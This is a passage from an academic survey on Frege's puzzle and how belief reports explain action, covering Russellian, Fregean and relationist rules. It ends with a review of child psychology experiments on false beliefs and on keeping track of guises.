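David Braun defends the Russellian view against Michael Devitt by lowering the requirements for an explanation. Devitt thinks that a name's meaning includes the way it refers to its bearer. He objects that if names contributed only their bearers to belief reports, the reports couldn't explain what people do. "Fred believes that Clemens is vain" would mean the same as "Fred believes that Twain is vain", but only the report with "Clemens" seems to explain the letter.

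Braun thinks that Devitt makes false assumptions about explanation. He borrows the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that an ideal explanation of an event would describe everything that led to it, together with all the laws involved. Nobody has ever given such an explanation, but small parts of one can still be good explanations. For example, we can explain a barn fire by saying that someone dropped a cigarette, even though most dropped cigarettes don't start fires and we haven't mentioned the dry straw. Similarly, "he believes that Clemens is vain" can explain Fred's letter by identifying one of its causes, without mentioning how Fred thinks of Clemens.

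Braun has to accept that "he believes that Twain is vain" explains the letter equally well, even when Fred has never heard of Twain. He can say, as Salmon does about belief reports in general, that this is true but misleading. Devitt could answer that reports explain behaviour because they convey how the believer refers to things, so this information must be part of their meaning. But this doesn't follow, because a remark can help us understand something through what it merely suggests, as when we learn from "Jane became pregnant and she got married" that the pregnancy came first.

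On Devitt's original theory, replacing one name with another for the same thing can turn a true belief report into a false one. That theory doesn't deal well with Kripke's puzzle about Pierre, so Devitt revised it. Braun argues that the revised theory, once we work out the details, lets us replace one such name with another without making a true report false, as the Russellian view does.

Braun's reply works best after the event. Once Fred has written his letter, we know that his belief and desire combined to produce the action, and we can cite them as causes. But when he has only just heard some gossip, we can't use a report that leaves out the guise to predict whether he will write. Crawford's de re explanations had the same weakness. Braun says elsewhere that people can have attitudes in *matching* or mismatching ways, an idea Schneider took from him. Fred's wish matches his belief about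 Clemens but not his belief about Twain. A Russellian can use matching to say when (R) will fail, as long as it doesn't become part of the rule.

### White ravens

Almotahari and Gray give the most careful version of the claim that Frege cases are exceptions. They call it *exceptionalism* and define it using a relation between thoughts called *coordination*. Two thoughts about one thing are coordinated when the thinker takes them, without further inference, to be about the same thing. Someone who thinks that Clemens is vain and that Clemens is old can conclude at once that somebody is both vain and old. But if Fred thinks that Twain is vain and that Clemens is old, he can't draw this conclusion unless he learns that Twain is Clemens.

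According to exceptionalism, a person is not a counterexample to a rule about beliefs, desires and actions merely because the following three things are true:

- The rule requires the person to have attitudes about one and the same thing, as (R) requires a desire about y and a belief about y.
- The person has these attitudes, but they are not coordinated.
- The person doesn't do what the rule says.

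All three are true of Fred when he hears that Twain is vain, so (R) survives.

Almotahari and Gray compare Pierre to an albino raven. "Other things being equal, ravens are black" is a good generalisation, and white ravens don't refute it. We have to mention genes to explain what makes an albino an unusual raven, even though genes aren't part of the generalisation. Russellians treat coordination as a fact about how the mind is built, not as part of what anyone believes. So they can likewise use it to describe the exceptions to (R) without adding it to the rule.

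We could try to avoid exceptions by replacing "ravens are black" with a stricter generalisation about the genes that produce black pigment, and "ravens have two wings" with one about the genes that produce wings. But we would then miss how the two facts are connected. Natural selection shaped the colour and the wings of the same birds, and black feathers are useful to a raven partly because of its other features. Almotahari and Gray conclude that we can sometimes learn more from a rule with exceptions than from a stricter one.

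The comparison also helps answer Arjo's objection. An albino raven is an exception to the rule about colour, but it has two wings for the same reason as any other raven. Similarly, nobody is abnormal just for being in a Frege case. Oedipus is an exception to rules that would have him avoid Jocasta, but he follows other rules normally. He wants to marry her and believes that she wants to marry him, so he proposes. Almotahari and Gray aren't sure whether Fodor meant to put people like Oedipus beyond explanation altogether, but they find that idea extremely implausible and don't rely on it.

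Other things being equal, albino ravens are white, and this is worth knowing even though albino ravens are not a species. Similarly, psychologists could have useful generalisations about people with uncoordinated attitudes without concluding that coordination is part of content. Schneider's principle seems to be such a generalisation.

Almotahari and Gray admit that this can look like blatant special pleading. Biologists have reasons to call albinism abnormal even if they have no generalisation about colour to save. Russellians may seem to call Fred abnormal only because he doesn't fit their theory, even though the theory is supposed to fit the explanations.

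Their answer is that when a person's belief and desire together give them a reason to act, it is normally no accident that the two are coordinated. In their example, Frederica cares about her neighbour Stefani Germanotta, so she drops by for a chat, notices that Stefani is unhappy and later phones to cheer her up. To find this out, she relies on what she already knows about Stefani, such as where she lives and how she usually talks. Now suppose Frederica hears on the radio that the singer Lady Gaga is unhappy. Gaga is Stefani, but Frederica doesn't know this, so she doesn't phone. Her new belief happens to be about the person she cares about, but it didn't come from her interest in that person.

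Almotahari and Gray use "normal" to mean what happens when a mind works as it should, not just what happens most often. They agree that coordination can be a matter of luck. Fred's friend might have tossed a coin to decide whether to call the man Clemens or Twain, and Fred would then have written his letter only because of how the coin fell. But if such luck were typical, it would be a mystery why rational action so often succeeds.

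This is a better answer than Fodor's, because it concerns how people come to have the attitudes that (R) mentions and doesn't require them to be right about everything that matters. But Fred still differs from the albino raven, whose genes fail to produce pigment, because nothing in his mind has failed. He has no evidence that Twain is Clemens, and he would be reasoning badly if he treated them as one man. Almotahari and Gray can reply that Fred isn't malfunctioning and that only the way he came to meet the conditions of (R) is abnormal.

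The driver at the airport is harder to describe in this way. He is searching sensibly for his passenger, and seeing her without knowing who she is is an ordinary part of that search. One reason to count him as an example of what Almotahari and Gray have in mind is that his sign is meant to connect his two ways of thinking of her, and he will greet her as soon as it does. Until then, he is an exception of a kind that anyone can foresee.

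Even if exceptionalism is right, it shows only that Fred's case does not refute (R). A rule that required Fred to think of Clemens in the same way in his belief and his desire would fit both versions of his story without an exception. Almotahari and Gray prefer (R) because they think the stricter rule includes detail that a good law should leave out.

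## Do finer-grained contents explain action better?

Fred writes a fawning letter when he hears that Clemens is vain, but not when he hears that Twain is. Philosophers who don't want to treat his inaction as an exception to (R) can add a condition, so that (R) doesn't apply to Fred when he hears about Twain. They disagree about which condition to add.

### Two stricter rules

Fregeans think that what Fred believes about the man includes a sense, and that he attaches one sense to "Clemens" and another to "Twain". Almotahari and Gray turn this idea into a rule, (F). If "wants" and "believes" still report only referential content, it amounts to this:

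> Other things being equal, if x wants y's favour, believes that y is vain, and thinks of y through the same sense in both the desire and the belief, x will flatter y.

When Fred hears that Clemens is vain, his desire and his new belief both present the man through the "Clemens" sense, and he writes the letter. When he hears that Twain is vain, the belief presents the man through a different sense, so (F) doesn't apply and Fred's case is not evidence against it.

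Almotahari and Gray also formulate a rule, (C), that mentions coordination instead of senses. Applied to Fred, it is:

> Other things being equal, if x wants to be in y's good favour and believes that y is vain, and the desire and the belief are coordinated with respect to y, x will flatter y.

(C) gives the same results as (F) in both versions of Fred's story. Fregeans can accept (C), since they think two thoughts about a thing are coordinated exactly when they present it through the same sense. *Relationists* think coordination is part of the content of our thoughts but doesn't depend on senses. Russellians leave coordination out of both the content and the rules.

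### When are two senses the same?

To apply (F), we need to know when two senses are the same. By Frege's usual test, two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both could accept one and doubt the other. Most philosophers assume that this test is incompatible with the Millian view, because a rational person can doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Speaks argues in *Individuating Fregean sense* that we shouldn't take this incompatibility for granted, because it is surprisingly difficult to interpret Frege's test so that it has substantial consequences for which contents are the same.

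Peter illustrates one difficulty. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and rejects it when thinking of the statesman. If we apply the test to sentences, this sentence differs in sense from itself. If we apply it to Peter's separate thoughts instead, we can conclude that he has two senses for one name. But then our only evidence for two senses is that he accepts one thought and rejects the other, so the senses do little to explain why he does.

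We could identify senses in some other way, but then a person might have two thoughts with the same sense and not realise that they are equivalent. Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, imagines a language with two words for "or". Someone could use both words correctly, and find the same basic inferences compelling with each, without noticing that the words are interchangeable. Christopher Peacocke's theory identifies a concept by a few basic inferences like these, so it implies that the two words express the same concept. Yet this person might believe a sentence containing one word and not believe the same sentence with the other word in its place.

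If every inference a person would make affected the sense, the two words would probably differ in sense. But then hardly any two people would share a sense. It would also be hard to say what would have happened if Fred's beliefs had been slightly different. Suppose he believes that Clemens once lived in Missouri. We want to say that without this belief he would still have flattered Clemens, and for the same reason. But if every inference matters, then without the Missouri belief, his belief that Clemens is vain would have been a different belief.

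Chalmers treats a name's sense as an *intension*, a function that takes a way the world might be, considered as a candidate for how it actually is, and gives the thing the name would then refer to. As things actually are, Pierre's intensions for "Londres" and "London" both pick out London. In Lewis's Bristol world, however, the first picks out Bristol and the second picks out the decaying city around him, so the two names differ in sense for Pierre.

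Pierre doesn't need a description that fits only one city, as long as enough information would let him work out which city each name refers to. The same applies to people who know Feynman and Gell-Mann only as leading physicists. They could find out which man other people call "Feynman" and which they call "Gell-Mann". Pierre could do the same with "Platon" and "Plato", since he learned the names from different people.

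An intension doesn't by itself determine what someone is thinking about. The Pierre of the Bristol world has the same intension for "Londres" as the real Pierre, but he is thinking about Bristol. Almotahari and Gray explain that, for this reason, Chalmers's official view is that a Fregean content pairs an intension with the thing it actually picks out.

### Representing a thing as the same

The best-known relationist is the philosopher Kit Fine, who set out the view in his 2007 book *Semantic Relationism*. He distinguishes representing a thing *as the same* from representing it *as being the same*. If Fred learns that Twain is Clemens, he now believes they are the same, and so represents them as being the same. But when he thinks that Clemens is vain and that Clemens is old, he represents the man as the same in both thoughts without needing a further belief that Clemens is Clemens.

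Heck argues that we can't do without this distinction. Suppose Fred infers from "Clemens has died" and "Clemens is my neighbour" that his neighbour has died. If this inference needed the extra premise "Clemens is Clemens", Fred would also have to take the name in that premise to be about the same man as the name in the other two. He would need another premise for that, and so on for ever. At some point he must simply treat his thoughts as being about one man.

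Fine describes this using what he calls a *coordination scheme*. As Almotahari and Gray explain it, we list the referential contents of a person's attitudes, as a Russellian would, and mark which occurrences of a thing the person represents as the same. Fred's list contains a desire and a belief about the same man. We draw a line between the two occurrences of the man if Fred has heard that Clemens is vain, but not if he has heard that Twain is vain. The list is otherwise the same in both cases.

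Fine's more fundamental idea is the *semantic requirement*, roughly something that must hold given what the thoughts represent. There may be a requirement that Fred's desire be about Clemens, and another that his belief be about Clemens, but no requirement that the two be about the same person. That third requirement doesn't follow from the first two, so we can't tell whether it holds by examining each thought separately.

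Pierre's case shows why relationism might be attractive. He believes that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. A muddled neighbour might hold the same two opinions but know the city under only one guise. Both men's beliefs involve the same city and the same two opposed properties, but the two occurrences of the city are linked only in the neighbour's beliefs. A relationist can therefore say that the neighbour has contradicted himself in a way that Pierre hasn't. The same explanation works for Peter, even if he thinks everything he associates with "Paderewski" the pianist is also true of the statesman.

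Fine also thought that Frege's puzzle forces us to give up *compositionality*, the principle that the parts of a sentence and how they are combined determine what it means. Pickel and Rabern (2016), in *Does Semantic Relationism Solve Frege's Puzzle?*, worked out the relational account of logical languages that Fine had only sketched. They found that the account works technically only if coordination is added to the grammar, and that it is then compositional. This makes Fine's proposal less radical. It also suggests that coordination could belong to the form of a sentence, and Heck makes a similar suggestion about thoughts.

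### Coordination as a matter of form

Almotahari and Gray adapted Fred's story from one of Heck's. In Heck's version, Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. He admired Twain's books but isn't upset. Then the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died. Fred was very fond of Clemens, an eccentric neighbour, and he is miserable. It seems obvious that Fred has just come to believe that Clemens has died. But if a belief is only a relation to a referential content, he has believed this since he read the newspaper.

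Perhaps the grocer's news gives Fred some other belief, such as that his eccentric neighbour has died, or that the person named "Sam Clemens" has died. Or perhaps it leads him to combine two separate beliefs about this man into a single belief that he is his neighbour *and* has died. Heck accepts that Fred may acquire such beliefs, but asks why he didn't acquire them earlier, since Fred already believed, of this man, that he was his neighbour, that he was called Sam Clemens and that he had died. The obvious answer is that Fred didn't yet believe that Clemens had died, which is the explanation these proposals were meant to avoid.

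Heck concludes that Fred's belief that Clemens has died and his belief that Twain has died are different beliefs with the same content. They differ in how they are *formally related* to his other beliefs. His belief that Clemens has died is formally related to his belief that Clemens is his neighbour, so he can infer that his neighbour has died. His belief that Twain has died isn't formally related to his belief that Clemens is his neighbour.

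Even bad reasoning depends on such relations. Someone might argue, "If Clemens has died, Martha is upset. Martha is upset. So Clemens has died." This is a fallacy, since Martha may be upset about something else, but we can understand why someone might commit it. If we replace "Clemens" with "Twain" in only the first sentence, the argument makes no sense coming from Fred. The referential contents haven't changed, so Heck thinks the difference must be in the formal relations.

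Heck's rule for Fred would look like (C), except that coordination would belong to the form of his thoughts, not to what they represent. Heck suspects that people think in a mental language, and that two thoughts are formally related when the same mental word occurs in both. But Heck can state the rule without mentioning mental words, which avoids Aydede's difficulty about whether different people share them.

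Even if form can explain a great deal, Heck argues that a belief's content can't be just its truth value, with everything else left to formal relations. On Heck's view, formal relations connect particular places in the contents of two beliefs, such as the places that Clemens occupies, and a truth value has no such places.

In *Flaws of Formal Relationism*, Almotahari argues that the reasons for introducing formal relations are inconsistent with using them to defend Russellian propositions. He also argues that, if formal relationism is right, the fact that a thought is about a particular thing has no influence on what anyone does. Pierre's beliefs about Father Christmas illustrate one problem. If he believes that Father Christmas has a beard and that Father Christmas brings presents, he can combine the two beliefs as easily as Fred combines his beliefs about Clemens. So they seem to be formally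 related, although there is no one they are both about.

Heck answers the worry that content has no influence on action. Knowing only that someone has a belief about Clemens, under some guise or other, tells us little about what that person will do. But this is true of any single belief, since what people do also depends on what else they believe and want.

### Does it matter which sense it is?

Almotahari and Gray argue that anyone who accepts (F) because of cases like Fred's should accept (C) instead. According to (F), the desire and the belief must share a sense, but it can be any sense. If Fred wanted to please Twain, as he would put it, and heard that Twain was vain, he would flatter Twain. We could write one rule for the "Clemens" sense and another for the "Twain" sense, but we would need countless rules and would miss what they have in common.

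Heck makes the same point by imagining that the senses Fred attaches to the two names are swapped. The explanation of what he does would stay the same, because we have identified each sense only by the name it goes with, "Twain" or "Clemens".

If content includes only what the best explanations of behaviour need, and these explanations need only sameness of sense, they give us no reason to include the senses themselves. (C) states the sameness directly. Almotahari and Gray conclude that this form of Fregeanism, which they call *Relational Fregeanism*, collapses into relationism.

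A Fregean may object that something must explain why two thoughts are coordinated, and that a shared sense would explain it. Heck agrees that an explanation is needed, but thinks it could be a fact about mental symbols, which the rule needn't mention. To resist the collapse, Fregeans need an example in which the particular sense makes a difference to what someone does. Gray, in *Minimal Fregeanism*, likewise separates what senses explain from what sameness of sense explains, and thinks that earlier discussions of Frege's puzzle often left the two unclear.

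### A pigeon and some pennies

Almotahari and Gray's other argument is that (F) is too detailed to be a law. They begin with an idea about causes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Suppose someone has trained a pigeon called Sophie to peck at a button when it lights up red, but not when it lights up green. One day the light is scarlet, and Sophie pecks. We could say that she pecked because the button lit up, because it lit up red, or because it lit up scarlet.

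If the button had lit up in some colour other than red, she wouldn't have pecked, so "because it lit up" isn't specific enough. But if it had been some other shade of red, she would still have pecked, so "because it lit up scarlet" is too specific. Yablo therefore takes the red light to be the cause. In his terms, being red *screens off* being scarlet, meaning that she would still have pecked if the light had been red without being scarlet.

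Almotahari and Gray apply this to laws. "Matter conducts electricity" is too general, because a lot of matter doesn't. "Pennies conduct electricity" is true but too specific, because the same copper would conduct even if it had never been made into a penny. "Copper conducts electricity" is a better law, though "metal conducts electricity" may be better still. They call a law *proportional* if it is neither too general nor too specific.

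To test whether (F) is proportional, they take the version of the story in which Fred hears that Clemens is vain. They suppose that Fred's desire and belief had kept the same referential content, but that he hadn't thought of the man as Clemens in both. Fred would still have flattered Clemens if he had thought of him as Twain in both, because the desire and belief would still be coordinated, but not if he had thought of him as Twain in only one.

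When we ask what would have happened, we normally imagine the smallest change that makes the supposition true. Almotahari and Gray use an example about coins to answer the suggestion that replacing one sense is a smaller change than replacing two. Two pennies left the same mint one second apart, both with the Lincoln Memorial on the back. If one had had a different design, the other would almost certainly have had it too. The mint could easily have chosen another design years before, but it would be very strange for it to switch designs in that one second.

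Almotahari and Gray think Fred's desire and belief are like the pennies, since the coordination of two such attitudes is normally no accident. The smallest change would therefore replace both senses, and Fred would still write his letter. If so, (R) screens off (F), and the senses in (F) add nothing to the explanation, like the fact that a piece of copper is a penny. Almotahari and Gray deny that (F) is the law that explains what Fred does, but they don't say it is false.

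This argument gives good reason to think it doesn't matter whether Fred thinks of the man as Clemens. But (F) doesn't require him to. In the imagined situation, he still thinks of the man through the same sense in both his desire and his belief, so he still satisfies the general rule. The test counts against (F) only because Almotahari and Gray apply it to the instance of (F) that mentions the "Clemens" sense.

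(C) passes the same test when we apply it to coordination. Had Fred's desire and belief had the same referential content without being coordinated, he wouldn't have flattered anyone. Whether they are coordinated matters to Fred's action as the difference between red and green matters to Sophie's, whereas which sense they share matters no more than the shade of red. So the test supports collapsing (F) into (C) more than it supports (R), and Almotahari and Gray need a different argument against (C).

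### Should a rule mention coordination?

Almotahari and Gray's argument against (C) starts from their view of what explanations by belief and desire are for. The central explanations, which they call *rationalising*, show why an action had a good chance of getting the person what they wanted. They think only these explanations tell us what content is. Other rules about people's beliefs can be useful without telling us this. Such rules are like the rule about albino ravens, whose whiteness natural selection doesn't explain in the way it explains the blackness of other ravens.

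They then ask whether a *lack* of coordination ever helps to give someone a reason to act. Suppose Frederica wants her neighbour Stefani to be happy, and thinks Stefani is mean-spirited and enjoys hearing about miserable celebrities. She hears that Lady Gaga is unhappy, so she phones Stefani to tell her. Stefani is Lady Gaga, but Frederica's attitudes towards her under the two names aren't coordinated. This lack of coordination isn't why Frederica has a reason to phone, since she would have had the same reason if the unhappy celebrity had been Miley Cyrus. The rule she follows is about telling one person of another's misfortune, and it applies whether or not they are really the same person.

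Coordination clearly matters, but Almotahari and Gray think it is just the normal way of having attitudes that fit together. If so, (C) and (R) describe the same pattern, and (C) only mentions a condition that (R) leaves in the background. We often leave conditions unstated. For example, we say that a match lights when someone strikes it, without mentioning that it needs oxygen.

A Fregean or a relationist could reply that coordination belongs in a rationalising explanation, because without it people's plans would succeed only by luck. But whether flattery succeeds depends on who receives it. If Fred had flattered Twain for no good reason, he would still have pleased Clemens. This suggests that an action's success depends on referential content, as Russellians say, while the person's *reason* for expecting success depends on coordination. Since a rationalising explanation should cover both,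 it isn't obvious that coordination should be treated as a background condition.

Heck raises a problem about timing. In the version that Almotahari and Gray discuss, Frederica hears on the radio that Gaga is unhappy and does nothing. Later she goes next door, finds that Stefani is unhappy and tries to cheer her up. She already met the Russellian rule's conditions while listening to the radio, so it is hard to see how the rule can explain what she does later.

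Almotahari and Gray answer that the rule explains why she tries to cheer Stefani up, but not why she does so now rather than earlier. To explain the timing, we need what they call a *mixed-level* rule, which mentions both what she believes and whether her attitudes are coordinated. They point out that critics of Fodor who offer rules that Russellians supposedly can't accept tend to choose rules about when people *don't* act. They take this to show that such rules aren't the central ones.

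This is consistent, but it makes the central rules less useful than they first seemed. People often want to know why someone acted at one time and not another, and the answer can simply be that the person recognised somebody. Heck once saw a cat through a study window and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe, an indoor cat who had evidently escaped. Heck thinks a psychology that can't explain such discoveries leaves out something that happens all the time. Almotahari and Gray can explain them with a mixed-level rule, so they avoid this objection to Fodor, but they then have to use coordination to explain a very ordinary event.

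It also makes the comparison with ravens less convincing. Aydede and Robbins suggest we might allow only exceptions that are fairly rare and involve something pathological. Albinism seems to meet this standard, but taking a minute to recognise a cat doesn't. So Almotahari and Gray have to rely on their weaker requirement that an exception be abnormal relative to a particular rule.

### Where a particular sense might matter

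So far, the Fregean has needed to appeal only to sameness of sense. Almotahari and Gray describe another position, *Substantive Fregeanism*, on which the particular sense involved can affect what someone does. They think this is the strongest form of the Fregean view and that their arguments don't refute it.

Thoughts about oneself give one reason to think that finer-grained contents explain action better. John Perry imagines that a bear is about to attack him in the woods. He believes that he is in danger, doesn't want to be hurt, and curls up into a ball. If he instead sees his own reflection in a mirror and takes it for another man, he believes that *that man* is about to be attacked. He doesn't want that man to be hurt, so he shouts a warning instead of curling up.

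In both versions, his belief and desire are about the same person and are coordinated, so adding coordination to the rule doesn't explain why he curls up in one and shouts in the other. A Fregean can say that a person curls up only if the belief and desire present the person in danger in the first-person way, the way we each think of ourselves as "I". A hiker watching the attack could also think of Perry as "that man" and want him to be safe, and wouldn't curl up either. The hiker hasn't mistaken one person for two, so the example doesn't depend on a Frege case.

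Some philosophers deny that first-person thoughts need special treatment in explaining action. Heck admits not really knowing what to say about such thoughts, but suggests that they may form a psychological kind because of their connections with perception and bodily feeling, not because of a special content. This might explain why Perry curls up, but until someone works out the details, his case is a serious difficulty for (C).

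Another reason comes from what people can know *a priori*, or without relying on observation. According to Chalmers and the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, Fred may be able to know a priori that if something is the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes and rivers around here, it is water, but he can't know a priori that if something is that liquid, it is H₂O. Yet water is H₂O, so the two claims have the same referential content. Almotahari and Gray say we could also suppose that each claim belongs to a body of beliefs with the same pattern of coordination. Neither reference nor coordination would then explain why Fred can know only the first claim a priori, but a difference between the intensions of "water" and "H₂O" could.

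Philosophers disagree about the facts here too. Some doubt that Fred can know either claim a priori, while Salmon's view suggests that he can know both. Almotahari and Gray don't try to settle this. They conclude that Fregeans who want to show that senses explain behaviour "shouldn't care about Frege cases" and should look for examples like these instead.

### Pierre's two trips

Suppose both of Pierre's travel agencies charge 50 euros for a weekend, and he wants a weekend in a pretty city. We can write a rule like (R) for him: other things being equal, someone who wants a weekend in a pretty city, believes that y is pretty and believes that an offer is for a weekend in y will accept the offer. Under a companion rule, someone who instead believes that y is ugly will refuse it. If we also require sameness of sense or coordination between the two beliefs about y, we get rules like (F) or (C).

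| Rules | French agency's offer | English agency's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Like (R), with no exceptions | Accept and refuse | Accept and refuse |
| Like (R), ignoring uncoordinated beliefs | Accept | Refuse |
| Like (F) | Accept | Refuse |
| Like (C) | Accept | Refuse |

If rules like (R) have no exceptions, they give the same conflicting predictions as de re reports. To get the right answers, a Russellian has to ignore predictions that depend on uncoordinated beliefs. So whichever rules we prefer, we need to know which guise Pierre connects with each offer.

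The rules differ more when we consider how sure Pierre is. Suppose he is 90% sure that Londres is pretty and 10% sure that London is. A Fregean can assign these figures to two different contents, and Heck can assign them to two beliefs with the same content. For a relationist, the two thoughts have the same content taken individually and differ only in how they are connected with others, so the figures would have to be assigned to something other than the content of each thought by itself.

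Knowing which of Pierre's thoughts are coordinated also doesn't tell us how he will react to something new. Suppose a third agency sends him a brochure that doesn't name the city and shows only a palace and a river. If he saw similar pictures in France, he will probably take it to be about Londres and accept. If the brochure instead shows a shabby street like his own, he will probably take it to be about London and throw it away. To predict this, we need to know something about *how* he thinks of each city, and a Fregean will say that senses provide this information. A relationist or a Russellian can say instead that his other beliefs about the palace and the street explain which city he thinks of. In Kripke's version of the case where Pierre has learned exactly the same facts under both names, neither answer helps us much to predict his reaction, and the best clue may be whether the brochure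 is in French.

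## How do people predict someone who does not know that two things are one?

A friend predicting which weekend Pierre will buy has to distinguish Pierre's two ways of thinking of London. Philosophers mostly rely on their own sense of what people would say about such cases. Psychologists have run experiments, usually with children, to find out when the ability to make this kind of distinction appears and what it involves.

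Most of the experiments build on the *false belief test*, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. Max puts his chocolate in one box and leaves, and someone moves it to another while he is away. From about the age of four, most children say Max will look in the first box. Younger children tend to say he will look where the chocolate is now. Max is wrong about where the chocolate is, but he doesn't believe that one thing is two different things.

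### A die that is also an eraser

In 1987 the psychologist James Russell ran an early test of whether children keep track of guises. *Mental files theory of mind* (Huemer, Perner and Leahy, 2017) reports that Russell told children that someone had stolen George's watch and that the thief had curly red hair. He then asked whether we can say that George was thinking he must find the man with the curly red hair. Children as old as six or eight found this difficult. But Russell asked what we can say, and an adult who read the report de re might reasonably answer yes.

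Apperly and Robinson (1998), in *Children's mental representation of referential relations*, also asked four- to six-year-olds to predict what someone would do. They showed the children a rubber die that also worked as an eraser. A puppet called Heinz saw the die go into one box and an ordinary eraser into another, but he couldn't tell by looking that the die was an eraser. Children who passed the false belief test usually said, correctly, that Heinz didn't know the die was an eraser. Yet when the experimenter asked where he would look for an eraser, they chose the die's box about as often as the other one, so they didn't use what they knew about his ignorance to predict his search.

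Apperly and Robinson thought the children were asking themselves, of each box, whether Heinz knew there was an eraser in it. In one sense he did, because he knew where the die was and the die was an eraser. This de re reading is good for some purposes, but it gives the wrong prediction. Apperly's doctoral thesis (1998) adds that children did better just after watching someone act wrongly because of such partial knowledge, but the improvement didn't last.

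In *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year-Olds*, Slezak suspects that philosophers make a similar mistake. He thinks intuitions about cases like Pierre's come from tacitly taking the view of an all-knowing storyteller, who describes a person's thoughts using facts the person doesn't know.

Unlike Pierre, though, Heinz thinks of the die in only one way. A Russellian can explain why he ignores it by saying that he doesn't believe, under any guise, that it is an eraser. So the experiment tests whether children keep track of what someone knows about a thing, but it doesn't involve a Frege case.

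### A bunny that is also a carrot

In *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed* (2015), Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues used a Frege case involving a soft toy bunny that became a carrot when turned inside out. A puppet called Susi saw the bunny go into box 1, then left. While she was away, the experimenter turned the toy into a carrot. Susi came back and saw the carrot move from box 1 to box 2. The test question was where she would look for her bunny.

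The right answer is box 1, because Susi thinks the bunny is still there. She believes of one toy that it is in box 1 and also that it is in box 2, so de re reports of her beliefs don't tell us where she will go. Another toy was a sock, red on one side and blue on the other. That version is especially close to Pierre's case, because Susi takes one sock for two, as he takes one city for two.

In the first study, 20 four- and five-year-olds faced this problem. Fifteen passed a false belief test, and 12 of those also answered correctly the first time they had a toy like the bunny. The sock was no harder. Two more studies, with 23 and 26 children, gave similar results. The last one used a pen that rattled and a doll called Peter who was unrecognisable in a firefighter's uniform. Scores on these tasks and on the false belief test correlated at about 0.8 after the researchers allowed for age and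 vocabulary. Rakoczy and colleagues concluded that children begin to understand false beliefs and guises together. They thought earlier tests had been harder for other reasons, such as having two erasers to keep in mind.

Rakoczy and colleagues also tested whether the children were just naming the first box. They asked a second group where Susi would look for the *carrot*, and with a third group they let Susi watch the toy being turned inside out. The right answer for both groups was box 2, and children gave it more often than they would have by guessing.

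However, on the first trial with toys like the bunny, children who passed the false belief test did worse than those who failed it. In these two groups, 15 of the 19 children who failed the test correctly chose box 2, compared with 10 of the 21 who passed. The numbers are small, but children who had recently learned that people can be wrong about where things are may have been too ready to expect Susi to be wrong.

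### Treating everyone like Pierre

Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015), in *Mental files and belief*, tested this more thoroughly with 51 children aged three and a half to seven, using objects such as a ball that was also a rattle. In one version, Susi didn't know that the ball was the rattle, and in another, she was there when the experimenter demonstrated this. The experimenter then hid the object in his hands, shook it, told Susi he had a rattle and moved it to box 2.

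They also gave the children a *second-order* false belief test, in which the children judge what someone believes about her own knowledge. Susi hasn't seen a marble move from one box to another, and the children have to say whether she will claim to know where it is. The correct answer is yes, because she thinks she knows. Children usually pass this test about two years after they pass the ordinary one.

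Of the 24 children who passed only the ordinary test, at least 80% correctly said that Susi would look for the ball in box 1 when she didn't know that the ball was the rattle. When she did know, only 20% correctly said that she would look in box 2. Younger children who failed the false belief test and older children who passed the second-order test both did much better. Perner and colleagues repeated the comparison with 32 other children, and 24% of those who passed only the ordinary test got the second version right.

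Perner and colleagues had predicted this result from their theory of *mental files*. A mental file holds what someone knows about a thing under one way of thinking of it. A child who knows that the ball is a rattle has one file for it as a ball and another for it as a rattle. The child links the two files, so information in one is available when the child uses the other.

To keep track of Susi, the child needs further files for what *she* thinks, which Perner and colleagues call vicarious files. The child connects these with their own files to show that they are about the same object, but doesn't let information pass freely between the two sets, because Susi may be ignorant or mistaken. According to the theory, children who pass only the ordinary test make these mistakes:

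1. They give Susi a "ball" file and a "rattle" file, because they have both themselves.
2. They don't link Susi's two files, even when she knows that the ball is the rattle.
3. When Susi hears that the rattle has moved, they update only her "rattle" file.
4. When someone asks where she will look for the ball, they consult her "ball" file, which still places it in box 1.

These children answer correctly if Susi doesn't know that the ball is the rattle, since her files shouldn't be linked, but incorrectly if she does know. They can keep guises apart but don't link them when they should, so they predict what each person will do as if that person, like Pierre, didn't know that the two things are one.

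The theory also explains the children's mistake about Heinz. They know that the die is an eraser, so they wrongly attribute to him an "eraser" file for it, and then find two erasers among his files.

An adult who knows Pierre's story would have one file for London and two vicarious files for Pierre, one for "Londres" and one for "London". Both would be connected to the adult's own file but not to each other. The missing link between Pierre's files has much the same role as the missing coordination in (C). Peter is harder to represent, because files in this theory are distinguished by their labels and both of his are labelled "Paderewski". We would have to label them "pianist" and "statesman", or find some other way to distinguish them.

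Another possible explanation of why children fail when Susi knows everything is that the test situation confuses them. In *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults*, Yeung and Cheung (2024) mention evidence that features of the test situation confuse children between four and nine, especially when the person they are predicting has full information. A child might wonder why an adult is asking something so obvious, and look for a trick. But the children did well when the experimenter called the object "a thing that rattles" instead of "a rattle", though the question was just as obvious. An explanation based on the test situation needs to account for this effect of wording. The theory predicts it, because "a thing that rattles" describes the ball without requiring a new file.

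Huemer and colleagues then tested 129 children with the die and eraser, and had to revise the theory. They varied whether Heinz saw the die or only heard about it, and whether this happened before or after the children learned that it was also an eraser. The 70 children who passed only the ordinary false belief test did no better than chance (47%) if Heinz saw the die after they had learned its second use, but at least 73% were right in each of the other three versions. Huemer and colleagues concluded that children open files for Heinz when he comes across the object, rather than simply copying their own, and that if he sees it, they open one for each thing the children know it to be.

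Other explanations of the children's difficulty don't predict these differences. But the theory now has several special assumptions about how children at one stage manage their files, and Yeung and Cheung warn that it may be criticised as too complicated.

### Does understanding guises come later?

In *The Development of Understanding Opacity in Preschoolers*, Gut, Haman and colleagues (2020) doubt that children understand false beliefs and guises at the same age. They point out that Rakoczy and colleagues had told the children they were playing a trick on Susi, so the children may simply have expected her to look in the wrong place.

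In their own experiment, 120 Polish children played with a toy car that had a pen hidden inside it. A second experimenter had seen only the car, and the children had to say whether she knew there was a pen in the box. The children also heard about a police officer who helped a girl called Anna across the road. After the second experimenter left, they learned that the officer was Anna's father. They then had to say whether the experimenter knew that Anna's father had helped Anna. The table gives the percentage of children at each age who answered correctly.

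| Age | False belief | Car and pen | Officer and father |
|---|---|---|---|
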